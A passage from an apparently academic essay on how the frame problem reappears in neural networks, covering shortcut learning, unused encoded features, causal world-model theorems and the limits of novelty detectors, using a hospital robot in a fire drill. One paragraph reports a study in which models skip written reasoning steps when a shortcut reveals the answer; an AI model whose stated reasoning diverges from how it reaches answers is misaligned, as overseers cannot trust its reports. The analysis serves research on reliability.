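5. So the relevance problem returns, as a failure to notice.

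A network "treats a feature as relevant" if the feature affects what the network does. On this reading the opening premise is roughly true, but several features may reduce the loss equally well, and then the loss alone doesn't determine which ones the network will use.

Nunes and Antunes describe how relevance can change after a language model is trained. Developers usually freeze its weights, while the language people use keeps changing. A network that kept learning might catch up, but only if its feedback showed that something was wrong, and the hospital robot gets its usual reward during the drill. Even with frozen weights, though, a model can behave differently when its input changes. If a language model controlled the robot and a nurse typed "fire drill, keep out of the east corridor", it could choose a different route. The second premise is therefore true, but it doesn't imply that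 the agent will act badly.

The premise that the system must recognise the change is too strong. A robot that always kept three metres away from beds would stay clear of the evacuation without recognising it. A person could also recognise the change instead, for example a porter who sees the robot coming and switches it off. The premise holds when the system's existing habits don't happen to suit the change and nobody else catches it in time.

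The argument rests mainly on the claim about ordinary training. Suppose the designers give the robot an extra output meant to signal that something important has changed. If nothing important changes during training, a good signal earns no more reward than a useless one, so training has no tendency to produce a good one. The designers can add fire drills to the training, and the robot can then learn to recognise them. But the drills are now part of the training distribution, and the same question arises about any change the designers left out.

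A general ability to recognise changes may develop anyway. A network trained on thousands of different changes may get better at detecting changes that weren't in its training, much as someone who has lived in several countries may be quicker to notice that local customs differ. So the premise should say that ordinary training doesn't guarantee a way to recognise the change.

With these amendments the argument succeeds, but it shows only that an agent can do very well throughout training and still fail to notice that different things now matter. Such an agent acts too soon, like Dennett's R1, rather than never acting, like R2D1. The argument doesn't establish how often this will happen.

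### Induction, more data and reasoning

One objection is that the relocated frame problem is just the problem of induction. Past examples never settle what any learner, including people and networks, should do in a new kind of case. James Fetzer made a similar claim about the original frame problem, and other philosophers disputed it.

The objection is right about how the robot came to have the wrong rule, but it explains less well why the robot failed to notice. Two visitors to a foreign country may have the same experience and both have no idea what a road sign means. They are equally bad at predicting what lies ahead, but one may realise this and ask someone while the other drives on. An objector could answer that the careful visitor has learned from earlier cases that unfamiliar signs tend to matter, which is also induction. That seems correct, and it means that we can't demand an agent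 that recognises every possible change, but we can still ask for one that recognises the changes a sensible person would.

An agent can also fail after it has learned what it needs by induction, as Dennett argued with R1D1. A language model that can explain what robots should do in a fire drill might not use that knowledge while making a delivery.

A more practical objection is that if the training data is varied enough, few situations will be unlike it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* gives several reasons to think that a modern image network is unlikely to make the tank mistake. Engineers routinely brighten, darken, crop and flip their training images at random, which makes overall brightness a poor clue. They also often start from a network that has learned to sort more than a million images into 1,000 categories. Those images come from many people and cameras, and a shortcut that works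 for one category will rarely work for the rest.

This is a strong objection, and the success of language models supports it. The same page also cites a less reassuring test of an older kind of image classifier, which recognised cars in 57% of cases on the collection of images it had trained on, but in only 36% on another collection. The classifier had learned something useful about cars, but also a good deal that applied only to its own collection.

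Variety has limits that more data of the same sort won't remove. Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways. A network doesn't need to see every combination if each feature has its own separate effect, but relevance often depends on combinations, as with an open door and an alarm. Training also minimises an average,

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. If one example in 100,000 is a fire drill and the network gets it completely wrong, with a loss of 1, the average rises by only 0.00001. And some changes happen after the data was collected, such as a new evacuation procedure. More varied data should make failures to notice rarer, which matters a great deal in practice. It gives less assurance about the failures that are left, since these will tend to involve situations that were rare or missing in training.

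The remaining objection is that a model that can reason may respond to an anomaly as Dreyfus's handicapper does, by stepping back and working out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Dreyfus for never explaining how people do this. Language models at least suggest a mechanism. A model can write out intermediate steps before it acts. Each step becomes part of the text that attention works on, so what the model treats as relevant can change while its weights stay the same. For example, if it writes "the doors are wedged open, which is unusual", the next step can consider why somebody wedged them.

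This weakens the argument for relocation considerably, because the model may work out the importance of a change that never occurred in its training. But a model that reasons only when it detects an anomaly must first detect one, like the handicapper. A model could instead check at every doorway whether anything important has changed, which would take a little time but wouldn't lead to R2D1's endless list. Its answer would then depend on the information it receives. If the robot's vision system passes on only "door open, path clear", the model can't discover the beacon by reasoning about that description. A search for alternatives can also fail, as it did for Bilalić's chess players, whose eyes kept returning to the familiar solution. Experiments are needed to find out how well language models do this.

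### Philosophers who think the problem persists

Long before language models were common, several philosophers and cognitive scientists argued that neural networks had not escaped the frame problem. In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) concluded that the problem was "no less serious" for connectionism, the approach that models the mind with neural networks, than for symbolic theories. They doubted that networks could encode and process large amounts of complexly structured information. That doubt looks weak now that networks write long computer programs and prove difficult theorems. Their conclusion could still be true for a different reason, such as the one in the argument for relocation.

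Billing's *Achilles’ heel of cognitive science* (2011) drew the milder conclusion that the frame problem applies to many connectionist models to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia also cites Samuels (2010) for the view that the problem can arise in networks. If they are right, the relevance problem gives less reason to prefer networks to symbols as a theory of the mind, because both theories have to solve it.

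In *Framing the Predictive Mind*, Reynolds (2024) applies Dreyfus's criticism to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and works to reduce its errors. He argues that the theory has yet to explain how people determine what is relevant and switch flexibly between contexts. Some of these difficulties may be worse for predictive processing than for other theories, because it is meant to explain all of cognition with the same few elements.

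A robot built on this theory could detect changes through prediction errors, but it would still need another way to work out which errors mattered. In the fire drill, it would have predicted an unlit beacon, so the flashing would produce an error. But freshly painted green walls would also produce errors, all over the image.

The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues went further in 2024 and argued that no algorithm can fully capture how living things find what is relevant. On their view, an organism has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one before rules of inference can help. This is harder to accept now that language models regularly turn vague requests into definite tasks. A defender could reply that the people who wrote the training text had already done the hard part. That may be true, but the defender would still need to explain why the models also handle many requests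 that nobody had made before.

*The Metaphysics We Train* relocates the frame problem differently, based on its complaint that deep learning reduces context to calculation. A language model runs several attention mechanisms in parallel, each with its own learned measure of relevance, but combines their results in a single mathematical space. Everything that matters has to appear there as a quantity that the network can compare with others. The paper distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity. A model can express uncertainty by giving one interpretation 60% and another 40%, but the paper argues that ambiguity calls for judgement by someone with something at stake.

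It concludes that AI systems have no internal resources for questioning what they optimise, because they lack what Heidegger called care. This is too strong as a claim about behaviour. A language model can object to an instruction or ask whether a task still makes sense, and developers can train it to do so more often. The claim is more plausible for an agent like the hospital robot, which has no way to ask whether it should be making deliveries at all. But the argument for relocation already explains this without the concept of care, since asking would never have earned the robot extra reward in training.

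## How training settles what an agent treats as relevant

When several features would lower a network's loss equally well, the details of training determine which of them the network uses. They also determine whether it retains any information about the others, which it would need to detect that one of them had started to matter.

### How a weight grows

Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the computer runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the loss $L$, and calculates how a slight increase in each weight $w$ would change it. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

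$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This method is gradient descent.

Consider a tiny network that multiplies two inputs by weights and adds the results, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The right answer $y$ is +1 or −1, and the network's answer is the sign of $f$. With a common loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, each weight changes by

$$\eta \cdot y x_i \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}.$$

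The factor $yx_i$ is positive when the input points to the right answer, and larger when the input is stronger. The last factor measures how much the network still has to learn, and falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 once $yf$ reaches 5.

Suppose both inputs always point to the right answer, but the first is three times as strong. If both weights start at zero, the first weight grows three times as fast and multiplies an input three times as large, so it contributes nine times as much to the output. When $yf$ reaches 5, the first input contributes 4.5 and the second 0.5, and learning has almost stopped. If the two inputs later conflict, the network will follow the first. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026), an attention model similarly learns one feature at a time, starting with the most prominent.

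The weaker cue gained some weight during training, but the hospital robot's beacon gained none. The beacon never flashed, so its input and the gradient for its weight were always zero. Without weight decay, that weight keeps its random starting value. Many engineers do use weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each step, so the beacon's weight shrinks towards zero. The colour of passing trolleys does vary during training, but it has no bearing on the reward. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes a result in which training on small batches shrinks the weights on such irrelevant inputs even without weight decay. Training therefore does nothing to preserve a feature that might become useful later.

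### Shortcuts and simple rules

Geirhos and colleagues described the general pattern in 2020 as shortcut learning. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) summarises their view that models learn the easiest rule that predicts well in the training data, and that this rule may not work elsewhere. The paper's own experiments found that detectors of fake news and sarcasm relied on text length. The usual test, on a fifth of the data set aside from training, could not reveal this because the shortcut works as well on that fifth as on the training data.

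*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning by splitting the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the right answer that the core feature lacks, but after deployment it carries none. A system that relies on the spurious feature has learned a shortcut. This definition leaves out the important case where the core feature already determines the right answer. The other feature then can't add any information, but a network may still rely on it because it is stronger or easier to compute.

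*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which neural networks classified images that each combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph made no difference. Larger networks and several standard remedies didn't change this.

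LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a related result for a two-layer network. The right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input offers a shortcut because it matches the right answer in nearly all the examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it gets most examples right by a wide margin, learning slows down and the harder rule, comparing the two inputs, remains suppressed. The network ends up following the shortcut on almost every example, including almost all of those where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Without the third input, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn the harder rule.

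The theorem applies only when the share of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the harder rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. Exceptions may therefore correct a network if they remain a fixed share of the examples, though a few may not be enough.

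Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to calculate how many examples it takes. They treat a trained network as if it had chosen the rule $p$ with the lowest total cost in bits,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's bad predictions. For example, suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.25 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and costs 0.05. The intended rule becomes cheaper after $1{,}000/0.2 = 5{,}000$ examples. If the shortcut never fails in training, the two rules fit equally well and no amount of data will favour the longer one.

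On this theory, the hospital robot might not adopt the longer rule about open doors until it had trained on many fire drills. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with colours and watermarks, and the networks switched between features much as predicted. The theory also implies that more data can do harm, because a network with enough examples will learn complicated cues that hold only in its training environments.

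Neural networks don't necessarily prefer simple rules. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), some newer training methods lose one form of this preference because they don't learn a solution piece by piece, as gradient descent does. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that language models first learn how common each word is, and soon afterwards which word tends to follow which. But it suggests that the models may favour frequent patterns rather than simplicity itself, and that these patterns tend to be simple.

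Shortcuts also affect models that write out their reasoning. In the synthetic arithmetic problems of *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), certain numbers revealed the answer, and the model skipped steps more often when those numbers appeared. A model that could work out what is relevant by reasoning may therefore learn to skip that reasoning, at least where a shortcut was reliable in training.

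### Two cues that always agreed

A small example shows how this affects an agent's ability to notice a change. An agent chooses between two actions, +1 and −1, and the right one always equals the intended cue $s$. In training, a second cue $z$ always equals $s$. Each cue is +1 and −1 equally often, both in training and afterwards. After training, the agent's internal representation contains only $z$, and the agent acts on it. Later, $z$ becomes independent of $s$.

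| $s$ | $z$ | Share of cases in training | Share of cases later | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | right |
| −1 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | right |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1/4 | wrong |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1/4 | wrong |

The agent's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, but $z$ is still +1 half the time. An engineer might add an alarm that reads only $z$ and fires with probability 0.3 when $z$ is +1 and 0.1 when it is −1. It would fire in 20% of cases both before and after the change. It would also fire in 20% of the agent's errors, because $z$ is +1 in half of them. Choosing different probabilities wouldn't make the alarm better than chance at detecting errors. A long record of $z$ wouldn't help either, if the cases are independent.

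An alarm that fires when the two cues disagree works far better. It never fires on training cases, and it catches every error after the change. It gives the agent a reason to stop and ask, although it doesn't show which cue to trust.

The example is extreme. In practice, a change that separates two cues will often also make one of them more or less common, which an alarm could detect. An agent that received feedback would also detect that half its actions were failing. The example applies most directly when feedback is missing or comes too late.

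### A limit on any alarm

The same reasoning works for any representation and any change. Let $P$ be the distribution of the agent's representation before the change and $Q$ its distribution afterwards. An alarm fires on some set $A$ of representations. Its false-alarm rate is therefore $P(A)$, and its detection rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between the distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event:

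$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

The alarm's firing is one such event, so

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

An alarm that relies on an agent's learned representation can separate new conditions from old ones only as well as the representation does. If the total variation distance between the representation's distributions in old and new conditions is 0.1, an alarm that goes off in 2% of old cases can go off in at most 12% of new ones. If the distance is zero, the alarm goes off equally often in both, whatever its design.

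When there are finitely many possibilities, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. The distance is zero for $z$ alone. It is 1/2 for both cues together, because the probabilities in each of the table's four rows differ by 1/4. The alarm that fires on disagreement reaches this limit, with 50% detection and no false alarms.

Further processing of a representation cannot increase the distance, so adding more layers on top of $z$ would not recover $s$. Examining several cases together can increase the distance if it was above zero to begin with. With both cues, the chance that ten cases in a row show no disagreement after the change is 1 in 1,024.

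The bound applies to detecting a change, not to judging whether it matters. For example, painting the hospital's corridors green could bring the distance close to 1 even if the colour had no bearing on the agent's task.

### Features that networks encode but don't use

The two-cue example assumes that the agent has lost $s$ altogether. Good evidence suggests that many networks encode features that their outputs largely ignore.

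The last layer of an image classifier computes weighted sums of the features from earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, replaced this layer in trained networks and left the earlier layers unchanged. One of their tests used Waterbirds, a set of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In training, 95% of the birds had the matching background. After ordinary training, accuracy was 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This rose to 92.9% when they fitted the new layer to a small set of images in which the four combinations were equally common.

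They also trained a network on images in which every background matched the bird. Its accuracy was only 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but 94% on birds against plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but it often followed the background when the two conflicted. It had an advantage, though, because it had been trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs before Waterbirds.

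Another experiment used networks without this head start. Each image had a digit in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched images. But a simple classifier using the networks' last internal features could still identify the bottom half accurately when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing. Cars and trucks were harder to recover, unless a small share of the training images were mismatched. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that the most important components of what networks learn do respond to the cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues' result therefore seems to reflect what networks use more than what they encode.

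Later tests are less encouraging. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to recognising cancer in photographs of skin. Nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Among cases without a patch, a new last layer raised accuracy on malignant ones from 64% to 86% but lowered it on benign ones from 94% to 78%. Some of the network's units responded to the growth when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one. A new last layer cannot separate two features within a single unit, though it can combine several units to reduce the problem. These results rest partly on maps of what each unit responds to, which may be inaccurate.

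Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* why the method sometimes helps even when nobody has deliberately balanced the new data. They found that it helps mainly because the new data contain a better balance of cue combinations than the training data. When the balance was the same, last-layer retraining did no better than ordinary training. So the network may contain the neglected feature, but somebody still has to supply examples in which the two cues don't occur together.

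These findings change the diagnosis in many cases. If the representation still encodes $s$, the agent has detected the change but doesn't use it to choose its actions, and an alarm could in principle use the information. Some networks don't encode the relevant feature at all. Trinh and colleagues suspect that their game agent's internal state leaves out the coin.

The fire drill is also harder than these experiments. The shape of a bird varied during training and helped to predict the answer, so training somewhat favoured encoding it. The beacon never flashed while the robot trained on deliveries, so that training did not favour encoding the beacon. If engineers had started from a network already trained on varied images, some with flashing lights, the robot would be more likely to encode the beacon. It would still need to connect the beacon with what to do at the door.

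### What coping with change requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well enough across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model specifies which variables affect which, and with what probabilities, so the agent can use it to predict what happens when something outside the system alters one of them.

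The measure of performance is regret, the difference between the expected results of the best policy and those of the agent's policy. If the regret is at most $\delta$ for every change in the set, an observer who knows how the agent behaves under each change can reconstruct the model. The reconstruction has no errors if the agent is optimal, and for small $\delta$ the errors grow in proportion to $\delta$.

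A simplified hospital shows how the reconstruction works. The robot must decide whether to go through a door before it can see the other side. Going through is worth 1 if the way is clear and −4 if staff are wheeling beds through, and waiting is worth 0. Beds appear only during an alarm, with a probability $r$ that the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the robot that there will be an alarm with probability $p$. On average, going through is worth $1 - 5pr$, so the best policy switches to waiting when $p$ passes $1/(5r)$. If the robot switches at $p = 0.25$, the observer can infer that $r$ is 0.8, and so learns how alarms affect beds just by watching the robot's choices.

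The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent does well under every change that fixes or alters an environmental variable without regard to the others, and under every random mixture of such changes.
- The agent's utility, meaning what counts as a good result for it, is known and stays the same.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, later removed this assumption.
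- The best policy depends on the state of the environment, and the probabilities aren't so finely balanced that a variable's effects cancel out.

Richens and Everitt also tell the agent what has changed. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes without being told must have learned at least as much as one that is told. But an agent that copes only when told might never have noticed the change by itself.

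For the frame problem, the theorem's most serious limit is that it assumes a fixed list of variables. Richens and Everitt say that adding a variable to the environment is not naturally the kind of change they consider. The theorem doesn't answer Dreyfus's complaint that nobody can draw up the list in advance.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in an environment that stays the same. Suppose an agent can achieve goals consisting of up to $n$ steps in sequence, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

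$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 for an outcome with probability 0.5. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the limit is 0.007, seven times the probability itself. An agent can therefore do very well overall with almost no idea of how likely a rare event is. The theorem gives no guarantee about agents that optimise only for the next step, and it assumes that the agent can see the whole state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended it to agents that see only part of the state. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

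Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to the question of noticing, because nobody tells their agent which conditions it is in. Suppose the robot should go through a doorway on an ordinary morning but wait there in a drill, and the doorway looks the same both times because the beacon is now behind it. Yamin and colleagues prove that if the robot does nearly as well as possible in both conditions, the total variation distance between the distributions of its memory at the doorway in the two conditions is at least $1 - \eta_1 - \eta_2$. Each $\eta$ is the robot's permitted shortfall in one condition divided by the loss from acting wrongly at the doorway, after allowing for delay and for the chance of getting there. If each is 0.05, the distance is at least 0.9, and some alarm that read the robot's memory could have a detection rate 90 percentage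 points above its false-alarm rate. Where the same actions are best in both conditions, as with white and green corridors, the theorem doesn't require the memory to differ.

These theorems all concern agents that already perform well under the conditions in question, and they don't imply that ordinary training produces such agents. A robot that never encountered a drill could have a perfect training record without the memory that Yamin and colleagues describe. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average, and also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

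Knowing how the world works would also not be enough if the agent had learned the wrong goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note that Richens and Everitt take the agent's utility as given, whereas two goals may fit the same training equally well. If the hospital robot had learned only to make deliveries, it could correctly predict that going in would hold up the beds, and go in anyway.

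## What a novelty detector can and cannot register

Engineers often add a novelty detector to a trained network. The detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. With such a detector, the hospital robot might stop during the fire drill simply because the corridor was unusual, even though nobody had taught it what a fire alarm means. Whether this works depends on how the detector measures difference.

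### How the main detectors work

The simplest detectors use the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a score for each category $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$ with the softmax function. The detector takes the largest probability as the network's confidence and raises an alarm when that confidence is low. Some detectors instead use the entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when the categories share it equally.

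Other detectors measure distance in the network's representation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a common version, the Mahalanobis distance. The engineer runs the training examples through the network and records the features $e(x)$ that it computes just before its output. She then calculates the average $\mu_c$ for each category and the covariance $\Sigma$, which captures how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The score of a new input depends on the nearest average:

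$$s(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

A deviation raises the score more in a feature that varies little. If two features vary independently, one with a variance of 4 and the other with a variance of 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 16 in the second.

One-class models learn what ordinary inputs look like without dividing them into categories. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to map ordinary inputs close to a fixed point and scores a new input by its squared distance from that point. A network could meet this training goal perfectly by mapping every input to the point, so engineers have to restrict its design. Density models estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, and the detector flags the improbable ones.

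An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train on the same data from different random starting weights. If $H$ is entropy and $\bar p$ is the average of the networks' probabilities, their disagreement is

$$H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)},$$

the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies. Suppose two networks both give "enter" and "wait" a probability of 50%. Both terms are 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero, because the networks are unsure in the same way. If one is certain of "enter" and the other of "wait", the average is still 50% each, but neither network has any entropy of its own, and the disagreement is 1 bit.

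Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

### High confidence far from the training data

One might expect a network's confidence to fall as inputs become less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a very common type of network it eventually rises towards 100%. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs $\max(0, t)$, where $t$ is the unit's input. The proof has four steps:

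1. While no unit switches on or off, the network's scores are linear functions of its input. The switching points divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own linear functions.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves away in a straight line. A straight line that leaves one of these regions never re-enters it, so the input must end up in a region that it never leaves.
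3. In that region, the score for category $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. Unless the leading categories tie, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
4. The probabilities depend only on these gaps, so the largest one approaches 1.

With two categories and a gap of $0.1\alpha$, for example, confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 10$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 50$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$.

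The theorem holds in almost every direction, but images can't move arbitrarily far because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues still found overconfidence within that limit. A network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object had an average confidence of 94.9% on new photographs of them, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise. They then trained the network to give low confidence on noise images and others close to them. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise, the lowest possible with ten categories, and to 26.3% on house numbers. It was still 76.4% on photographs of 100 other kinds of object, which look much more like the training images.

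Later work removed the theoretical problem. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, average over many plausible settings of the last layer's weights. With two categories, the gap between the scores is then uncertain, with a mean $m$ and a variance $v$, and confidence depends on

$$\frac{|m|}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

Far from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and $v$ in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so the ratio levels off and confidence stays below 100%, though it may still be too high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same researchers, adds a term that makes the variance grow as $\alpha^3$. The ratio then falls to zero, and the network ends up giving every category the same probability.

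These results are about inputs that are numerically far from the training data. They don't imply that the robot will be unsure during the drill, because a picture of the corridor with a flashing beacon may differ from an ordinary one by only a few pixels. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) defines a distance-aware estimator as one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data under some distance function, which the engineer still has to choose.

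### Novelty and relevance

An input can be novel without any change in what matters, and what matters can change without the input looking novel. The hospital robot could meet all four combinations:

| | What matters is unchanged | What matters has changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar-looking input** | An ordinary morning with an open door | The ward behind an ordinary open door became an isolation ward overnight |
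| **Novel-looking input** | Someone has painted the white corridors green | Beacons flash and staff wheel beds through the doorway |

A novelty detector separates the rows of this table, familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, but the robot needs an alarm that separates the columns, situations it can handle from those it can't. The detector is right about the ordinary morning and the fire drill, so a test containing only those cases would make it look excellent. But it raises no alarm in the isolation ward, which looks familiar but is beyond the robot's competence, and it stops the robot unnecessarily for green paint.

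No threshold prevents both false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose a hospital robot encounters red tape across a corridor floor. Decorators may have left it there, or staff may have used it to mark an infected area. If the camera image is the same in both cases, the detector gives it the same score, so the robot will either stop needlessly for the decorators' tape or enter the infected area. The detector could use other information, such as the hospital's list of closed wards, but only if someone or something has already worked out that the list is relevant to the tape.

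The difficulty remains when the images differ. The paint alters far more of the image than the beacon does, so a detector that counted changed pixels would also stop for the paint if it were sensitive enough to stop for the beacon. An engineer could give flashing lights more weight and colours less, but this would work in the drill only because she already knew that flashing lights matter and wall colours don't. With the same weights, the detector might then overlook the red tape, where colour does matter. The engineer has to decide what is relevant in order to choose how to measure novelty, so the relevance problem remains.

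Novelty detectors can still be useful, because unfamiliar conditions and trouble often occur together, and a detector could learn from many past changes which kinds tend to matter. But the argument shows that no measure of novelty suits every task, just as a glass mug could be the right object for one owner and the wrong one for another.

Even a low false-alarm rate can also make most alarms false when relevant changes are rare. Suppose something relevant has changed at one doorway in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of these changes but also raises an alarm at 5% of the other doorways. About 98% of its alarms would be false, and staff would probably switch it off.

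### Evidence that detectors measure something else

People use detectors to find out whether an input came from a different distribution, but Li and colleagues argue that most detectors don't measure this directly. A confidence score measures the network's uncertainty about which of its categories to choose, and a distance score measures how unusual the input's features are.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Mahalanobis distance, used to detect the dogs as novel, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The training task had not required the features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in the network's representation, and a detector that relied on that representation could not reliably distinguish them.

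Li and colleagues also tested how well a better detector could do with the features of networks trained on 1,000 categories of photograph. They trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information a real detector would not have. Even this classifier could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the harder sets. Increasing scale reduced the error only slowly, and the error was still more than 5% for a very large network trained on images from across the internet.

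Their most telling result for the frame problem is that detection depends on which of the network's computed features the detector uses. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the features that best revealed a particular set of unfamiliar images raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those features made detection worse on other sets. An engineer would therefore have to know which shift to expect before choosing the features.

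A network's confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an image is familiar. It drops on familiar photographs that contain several objects. When Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks and several test sets.

An input can be improbable under the training distribution and still be unlikely to have come from anywhere else, which limits density models even though they seem better suited to the task. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar numbers have an average of 0, unfamiliar ones have an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers assigns −2 and 2 the same probability, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the familiar average far below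 0 assigns lower probabilities to larger numbers. It reaches 0.92, but only because the unfamiliar numbers happen to be larger.

Disagreement in an ensemble has a different weakness. It shrinks as the networks train on more familiar data, because it reflects what remains uncertain about the familiar task. Li and colleagues found that this made a related method worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Several copies of the hospital robot's network might still disagree during the drill, because their untrained weights on the beacon's input would differ, unless weight decay had shrunk those weights.

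Combining scores doesn't reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues found that adding confidence to distance improved detection for some networks and image sets but not for others. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a simple distance score to confidence did not improve detection of a classifier's errors, though a more sophisticated distance might have.

Another remedy is to train the network on examples of "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice. They also trained a network to give low-confidence answers on a large set of outside images. This improved detection on most of their tests, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. Similarly, a network trained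 to give low-confidence answers in green corridors would be worse at navigating them.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, which would be a better measure of novelty. But a picture of a green corridor does come from a different distribution, so even a perfect estimate would still make the robot stop because of the paint.

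### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging a detector by whether it catches the inputs that a network gets wrong. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ is the right one. An ideal detector raises an alarm exactly when the input is outside $D_f$. This is close to the definition of competence used here, applied to single answers.

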